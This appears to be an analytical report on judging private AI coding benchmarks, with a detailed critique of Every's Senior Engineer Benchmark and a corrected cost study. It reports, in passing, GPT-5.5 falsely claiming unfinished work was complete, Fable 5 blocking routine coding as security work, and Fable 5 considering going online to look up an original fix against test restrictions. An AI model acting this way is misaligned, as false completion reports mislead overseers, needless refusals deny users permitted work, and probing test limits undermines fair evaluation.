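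Outside testers would still have to send the tasks to the labs whose models they run. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private prompts for this reason. Outside testers who rerun a suite with very sensitive tasks may therefore have to leave some models out.

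### How Arjmandi's paper corrected itself

A suite's owner can correct mistakes that outsiders have no way to find. The August 2026 version of Arjmandi's study claimed that a solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's kit with Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as much as in Codex with GPT-5.5. A later review found that these figures were wrong, and Arjmandi withdrew them in a revision dated September 8.

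The main error was in counting tokens. Labs charge less for text that a model has already processed and stored in a cache. Anthropic's kit reports new and cached tokens separately, so the study's software added them together. deepagents reports a total that already includes cached tokens, but the software added them again. If an agent used 1,000 tokens, 950 of them involving the cache, the study recorded 1,950. The software also counted the cost of storing text in the cache twice. Together, these errors greatly affected the main run's recorded costs.

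| Configuration | Cost first recorded | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's kit | $275 | $242 |
| Opus 4.8 in deepagents | $3,129 | $406 |
| GPT-5.5 in the Codex kit | $251 | $251 |
| GPT-5.5 in deepagents | $1,938 | $292 |

The August version contained clues that cached tokens had been counted twice. It reported that about 48% of deepagents' tokens came from the cache, and attributed this oddly constant share to the way the agents worked. The real share was 87% to 98%, which the double counting had roughly halved. Arjmandi had also noticed that the records for deepagents overstated spending about fourfold, but hadn't found the cause.

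Arjmandi could repair the totals because the original usage reports from each turn of the agents' work had been kept. For deepagents, the wrong totals matched the double count exactly in 381 of the 391 records with such reports, which left little doubt about the cause. Arjmandi then compared the new estimates with the money spent from the study's accounts. The estimate for OpenAI was $543 against actual spending of $554, and the estimate for Anthropic was $701 against $989. Much of that last gap probably comes from 58 attempts that left no usage report. If all the missing money belonged to one harness, it could change which harness was cheaper with Opus, so the paper now treats that question as unresolved. The mistake didn't affect the pass rates, because the grader worked separately.

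Some problems couldn't be fixed because Arjmandi hadn't kept the records. The August version also claimed that a small experiment had ruled out one explanation for the extra cost, which was that deepagents let the model read longer tool outputs. The experiment cut the limit from 100,000 bytes to 30,000, but the study saved only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody can tell whether any output was long enough for the new limit to matter. The revision calls the experiment inconclusive.

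#### A plan that nobody had registered

The August version also described the study as pre-registered. Researchers pre-register a study by depositing a dated plan with an independent registry before they collect data, so that readers can tell which tests they planned and which they thought of after seeing the results. Arjmandi saved a plan in the project's own code repository on June 11, before any scored run, but never created a registration. A private folder on the Open Science Framework, which hosts such registrations, contained a file named "PREREGISTRATION", but the file described a different comparison, between four models.

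This matters because the study changed after June. The plan named Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for example, but Arjmandi tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The revision lists these changes, and they may all have been sensible, but outsiders have only Arjmandi's account of what the original plan contained.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows why registering predictions is useful. The researchers used published submissions from 35 agents to study how often model judges accept failed patches. They had registered a prediction that judges would make this mistake more often on tasks that more of the other agents could solve. They found the opposite and reported that the results contradicted their prediction. Without the registration, they could have claimed that they had expected this result.

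The September revision lists 13 claims from August and gives the current status of each. Readers can reasonably trust the revised figures more than the originals, but other private studies may contain similar errors that nobody has looked for. Labeling mistakes are common even in a lab's official documents. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level for one result from "max" to "high" and fixed figures in three sections that had named the wrong model. A dated list of corrections is usually a good sign, because an owner who publishes none may not have checked.

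### A checklist for readers

These questions are in order of how much the answers should change a reader's confidence in a private score.

1. Has anyone independent of the owner run the tasks or regraded the outputs? If not, has an outside test of similar work put the models in the same order?
2. Does the owner disclose every configuration and run it tried, and how it chose the ones it published? If it picked the best run, did it test that configuration again?
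3. Did one team test every model under comparable conditions, and does the table name the harness and effort level for each score? If some scores came from elsewhere, treat small gaps as uninformative.
4. Does the result help the owner sell something? A lead for the owner's own model needs more outside support than a lead for a competitor's.
5. Does the owner publish results for each task, and has it kept the original outputs and usage records so that it can correct a mistake?
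6. Did an independent party date the plan or a hash of the tasks before testing began?
7. Is there a dated changelog that covers corrections, changed tasks and models that the owner has removed?
8. Has the owner published sample tasks, and did it choose them at random?

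## A worked reading of Every's Senior Engineer Benchmark

In June 2026, Every reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 91 out of 100 on its hardest coding test, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 4.8. Every's method page, *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), describes how each model got its score in more detail than most owners of private tests give.

The test consists of one task. Every makes Proof, a collaborative document editor. Users created more than 4,000 documents after its launch, but repeated crashes locked them out of their work. Proof kept several versions of each document, including the live one, database rows and copies derived from them. Any of these, as well as Proof's repair routines, could change what counted as the document. For example, if a user deleted a paragraph and a repair routine then restored an older copy, the paragraph might come back, perhaps twice.

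Each model starts with Proof's code as of March 17, 2026, and notes about one outage. The opening prompt calls the code "vibecoded slop" (roughly, careless AI-written code) and asks for a plan to restructure it from first principles. Later messages tell the model to carry out the plan. A good rewrite makes one version of the document authoritative, sends every change through it, and deletes the code that maintained the other versions.

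Graders award points on six criteria. They treat the model's own tests only as supporting evidence, because such tests can pass without running the code that customers use. These are the results for version 1.0, dated June 9, 2026.

| Criterion | Points available | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear central rule and plan | 20 | 17 | 15 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Smaller, simpler system | 25 | 24 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
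| All routes use the new system | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| No leftover or unfinished parts | 17 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Proof that it works and past failures stay fixed | 25 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Changes survive restarts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 63 | 62.5 | 33.5 |
| Total without the plan | 80 | 74 | 48 | 46 | 21 |

Human senior engineers also rewrote the code. Their two results scored 89 and 96, partly because Every used them to calibrate the rubric. Fable's score of 91 suggests that its rewrite had most of the qualities Every valued in theirs, but it doesn't show that Fable is as good an engineer in general.

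### Newer models

On July 8, Every gave GPT-5.6 Sol 56 points, the latest score on this test. The same review lists Fable at 90 instead of 91 and doesn't explain the change.

In September, Every tested Fable 5.1 by asking it to build a clone of Proof from a single prompt. That test differs from the Senior Engineer Benchmark because the model starts with no old code to remove and no past failures to guard against. The public previews of Every's reviews of Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra give no Senior Engineer score either. Someone choosing between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 would have to guess from their predecessors.

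### Four models under different conditions

Every publishes one selected run per model, with no average and no estimate of how much scores vary between runs. In April, Every described 62.5 as GPT-5.5's "best run", so that score probably includes some luck. The method page doesn't give the number of runs behind any score.

Fable ran at max effort and the other three models at extra-high, one level lower. That could have affected the scores a lot. In May, Every reported that Opus 4.8 scored 63 at extra-high but only 42 at high, a 21-point difference that is three quarters of Fable's 28-point lead over Opus. The step from extra-high to max may add much less, and luck may account for some of the 21 points. But Every could have run both models at max, since Opus 4.8 also has that setting and Cursor used it in its own tests.

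The models also received different instructions after the opening prompt. Every told Fable to build the new system beside the old one, run the verification suites, and check each of its central rules against the code and tests. Those last two steps closely match the criterion about proof, on which Fable leads Opus 4.8 by ten points.

Every told Opus 4.8 to move the live product to the new system, remove the old ways of changing a document, and check the editor from end to end. The two criteria about simplicity and leftovers reward removing old code, yet Opus earned only 23 of their 42 points, compared with Fable's 37. So the instructions may explain some of Fable's lead on proof, but they should have helped Opus on simplicity.

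The other two models had more obvious help. Every challenged GPT-5.5 twice when it reported incomplete work as finished, and Every's description of the Opus 4.7 run mentions "operator babysitting". A person who catches a false report of completion is doing part of the senior engineer's job. Both models would probably have scored lower without this help.

#### The borrowed plan

GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written. Without the 20 planning points, the ranking stays the same, and Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 grows from half a point to two points.

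This subtraction removes the credit for the plan but not its effect on the rest of the work. A model that starts with a sound design can more easily earn the other 80 points. *GPT-5.5 Excels in Coding Execution with Opus 4.7 Plans*, a secondhand summary, puts GPT-5.5's scores with its own plans in the low to mid 50s. If that is right, the borrowed plan added roughly ten points, and GPT-5.5 working alone would score about ten points below Opus 4.8.

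GPT-5.5 received 16.5 points for planning when it used a plan by Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 received 12.5 in its own run. Opus may have written two plans of different quality, or the graders may have scored similar plans differently.

The borrowed plan may also explain why the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.5 points below GPT-5.5, even though Every called Sol a substantial improvement in daily coding. If GPT-5.5 scores in the low to mid 50s with its own plans, Sol's 56 is about level with it or slightly higher. Every's engineers noticed a larger improvement than that, so the test may also miss some of what they value.

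#### The software around the models

Every acknowledges that the models' tools differed but doesn't name the harnesses. It also doesn't say whether Fable's safety filters passed any of the work to Opus 4.8, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports happened in other people's tests. In its September review, Every recalled that Fable 5 had sometimes mistaken routine coding for security work and blocked it.

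Opus did worse on this task, so a switch to Opus would probably have lowered Fable's score and is unlikely to explain Fable's lead. But if a switch did happen, the 91 would be the score of an app that used two models.

### The graders and the weights

Every publishes the scores two model graders gave Opus 4.7. The Opus grader gave it 29 and the Codex grader gave it 38, and the official score is the average. In this one case, the grader from the same model family gave the lower score.

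The half-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is much smaller than this nine-point disagreement, so the table gives no reason to rank one above the other. Disagreement between graders is unlikely to explain Fable's 28-point lead. If two graders typically differ by nine points on the same work, the difference between two models that were each graded once has a standard error of about nine points, and Fable's lead is about three times that. This calculation is rough because it relies on a single pair of verdicts.

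Every doesn't say how many graders scored the other three models. For Sol, Every mentions a "final review" by its chief executive, Dan Shipper, so a person was involved in at least one score. Neither page states whether the graders knew which model they were judging.

The category scores are weaker evidence than the totals. Every reconstructed the category scores afterwards from saved evidence and made them add up to the official totals, because it hadn't published the original grading sheets. The scores out of 80 are therefore estimates. If Fable's planning score should have been 15 instead of 17, its score on the rest would be 76 instead of 74.

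With that caution, the category scores show how much the ranking depends on Every's priorities. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by five points on making the system simpler and trails it by seven on proving that it works. Each category is worth 25 points. If simplicity were worth 30 and proof 20, GPT-5.5 would lead 65.1 to 63.2, but with those weights reversed, Opus would lead 62.8 to 59.9. A team with bloated code could reasonably choose different weights from a team that must avoid another outage.

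Sol's result is more extreme. Sol added about 12,900 lines of code, spread over four cooperating processes. According to Every, Shipper attributed almost all of the 34-point gap between Sol and Fable to the two criteria about simplicity and leftovers. Fable earned 37 of the 42 points available on those criteria, so Sol must have earned only a few there and nearly matched Fable on the remaining 58.

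Sol's low score of 56 seems fair for this task, because the purpose was to replace a tangled system with a simple one and Sol built another complicated system. Every thinks the score understates Sol's ability, which is probably true of its coding ability in general.

### Whether the models could find the answer

Every put the March code in a new repository with no link to an online copy. It prohibited web search, GitHub, archived sessions and production logs, so that models couldn't read the fixes people made later.

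This precaution was especially sensible with Fable 5. In a different test, Snorkel AI (2026) recorded the model recognizing a change from an open-source project and deciding to check whether it could go online to see the original. Every doesn't explain how it enforced all of its prohibitions or say whether anyone searched the records for violations.

Models are less likely to have learned the fixes in training. The code dates from March 17, after the January 31 training cutoff that Arjmandi lists for Opus 4.8. But future models could learn what the graders reward from Every's method page, which now contains the prompt, the rubric and an example of a winning design.

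### The method page and the headline

On the day Fable 5 came out, Every published its review under the headline *Claude Fable 5 Is the Best Coding Model in the World*. The freely available text gives the scores as 91, 63 and 62. It doesn't mention that Fable ran at a higher effort level, that the follow-up instructions differed, or that GPT-5.5 used another model's plan.

Every gave Fable further instructions after the plan. Readers could also easily assume that Fable earned the 91 from a single prompt, because the score comes just after three projects that it built from one prompt each.

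Further down, Every calls Fable the strongest coding model it has tested. This describes the evidence much better than the headline does, because it limits the claim to Every's own tests. Every's staff had also used Fable for about a week on other work, so their opinion didn't depend on this score alone.

A dramatic verdict can help Every sell subscriptions, though it doesn't sell any of the models it ranked. In the review, Every invites readers to join and offers members a "Fable 5 Camp" three days later. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Every early access to later models, and Every disclosed this and said neither company had input on the reviews. A reviewer that depends on early access has some reason to stay on good terms with the labs, although Every has also published harsh reviews, including one in which it called Opus 5 frustrating in practice.

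Every deserves credit for its method page. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail covering matters such as leaks and the hidden requirements behind a score. Every provides much of one: the full prompt, the differences in follow-up instructions, the rubric, the prohibited sources, a run ID for each score and a frank list of limitations. Most of the objections above are possible only because Every published the facts behind them. The main omissions are the original grading sheets and the number of runs from which Every chose the ones it reported.

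### What the table supports

The table is good evidence that Fable 5, at max effort and with some direction, once produced a rewrite of Proof that Every's graders considered close to the engineers' versions. Fable is probably better than Opus 4.8 at this task, since it leads on all six criteria and by a wide margin overall. The size of the lead is uncertain, because effort, instructions and luck could each account for part of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are effectively tied, though GPT-5.5 had more help.

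With only one task, nobody can calculate how much the scores would change on other codebases. An outside test suggests that they might change a lot. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as tied at 34.7% on Senior SWE-Bench, where Every's test puts them 34 points apart. (Snorkel AI has also published a score of 29.1% for Fable 5, so its own figures have changed between editions.)

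Both results could be right. Senior SWE-Bench consists of many separate tasks, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug, while Every asks for one large redesign in which the model has to decide what to leave out. Every's staff describe a similar split in their own work, giving Fable the large, vague assignments and using Sol for most other things. A company about to replace a failing system should take Every's result seriously, but a company that mostly fixes bugs should give more weight to Snorkel AI's.

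### The cheapest useful rerun

The main doubt is how much of Fable's 28-point lead over Opus 4.8 would remain if both models worked under the same conditions. Every could get a first indication by rerunning Fable once at extra-high effort with the instructions Opus received. But if Fable scored 75, nobody could tell whether the lower effort, the new instructions or chance had caused the 16-point drop.

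Three runs of each model would give a much clearer answer. Both models come from Anthropic, so they can use the same version of Claude Code, and both should run at extra-high effort. The comparison can omit GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because they don't affect this question.

If every run of one model beats every run of the other, the result is informative only with at least three runs per model. Six scores can be split between two models, three each, in 20 ways, so if the models were equally good, all three Fable runs would beat all three Opus runs one time in 20. With two runs each, both Fable runs would beat both Opus runs one time in six.

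Every should write the follow-up messages before the first run. It could combine its two existing sets of instructions, so that both models have to build the new system, move the product to it, remove the old system and check the result. Both models should get these messages in the same order, and nobody should otherwise step in, even if a model wrongly reports that it has finished. Every should also record which model produced each response, in case Fable's filters pass some of the work to Opus.

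Before grading, Every should remove the models' names and mix the six rewrites with the two by human engineers. The Opus and Codex graders would each score all eight, and Every would average their scores for each rewrite and keep the grading sheets. Including the human rewrites adds little work and shows whether the grading has changed since June. If those two no longer score about 89 and 96, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones, but the comparison between Fable and Opus is still valid.

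Every doesn't publish how many tokens a run uses. If each run used 20 million input tokens and one million output tokens, it would cost $250 with Fable 5 and $125 with Opus 4.8 at list prices, before any discount for cached text. All six runs would cost $1,125, not including grading or someone's time.

Every should also decide in advance how it will read the result. If all three Fable runs beat all three Opus runs and the average gap is above 20 points, most of the June lead probably came from the model itself. If all three Fable runs win but the average gap is only five or ten points, most of that lead probably came from effort, instructions or luck. If the two sets of scores overlap, six runs are too few to name a winner, and a buyer would have little reason to pay twice as much per token for Fable based on this test.

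The same plan would work for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but Every would need a different codebase because either model may have learned from the method page how to score well on the current one.
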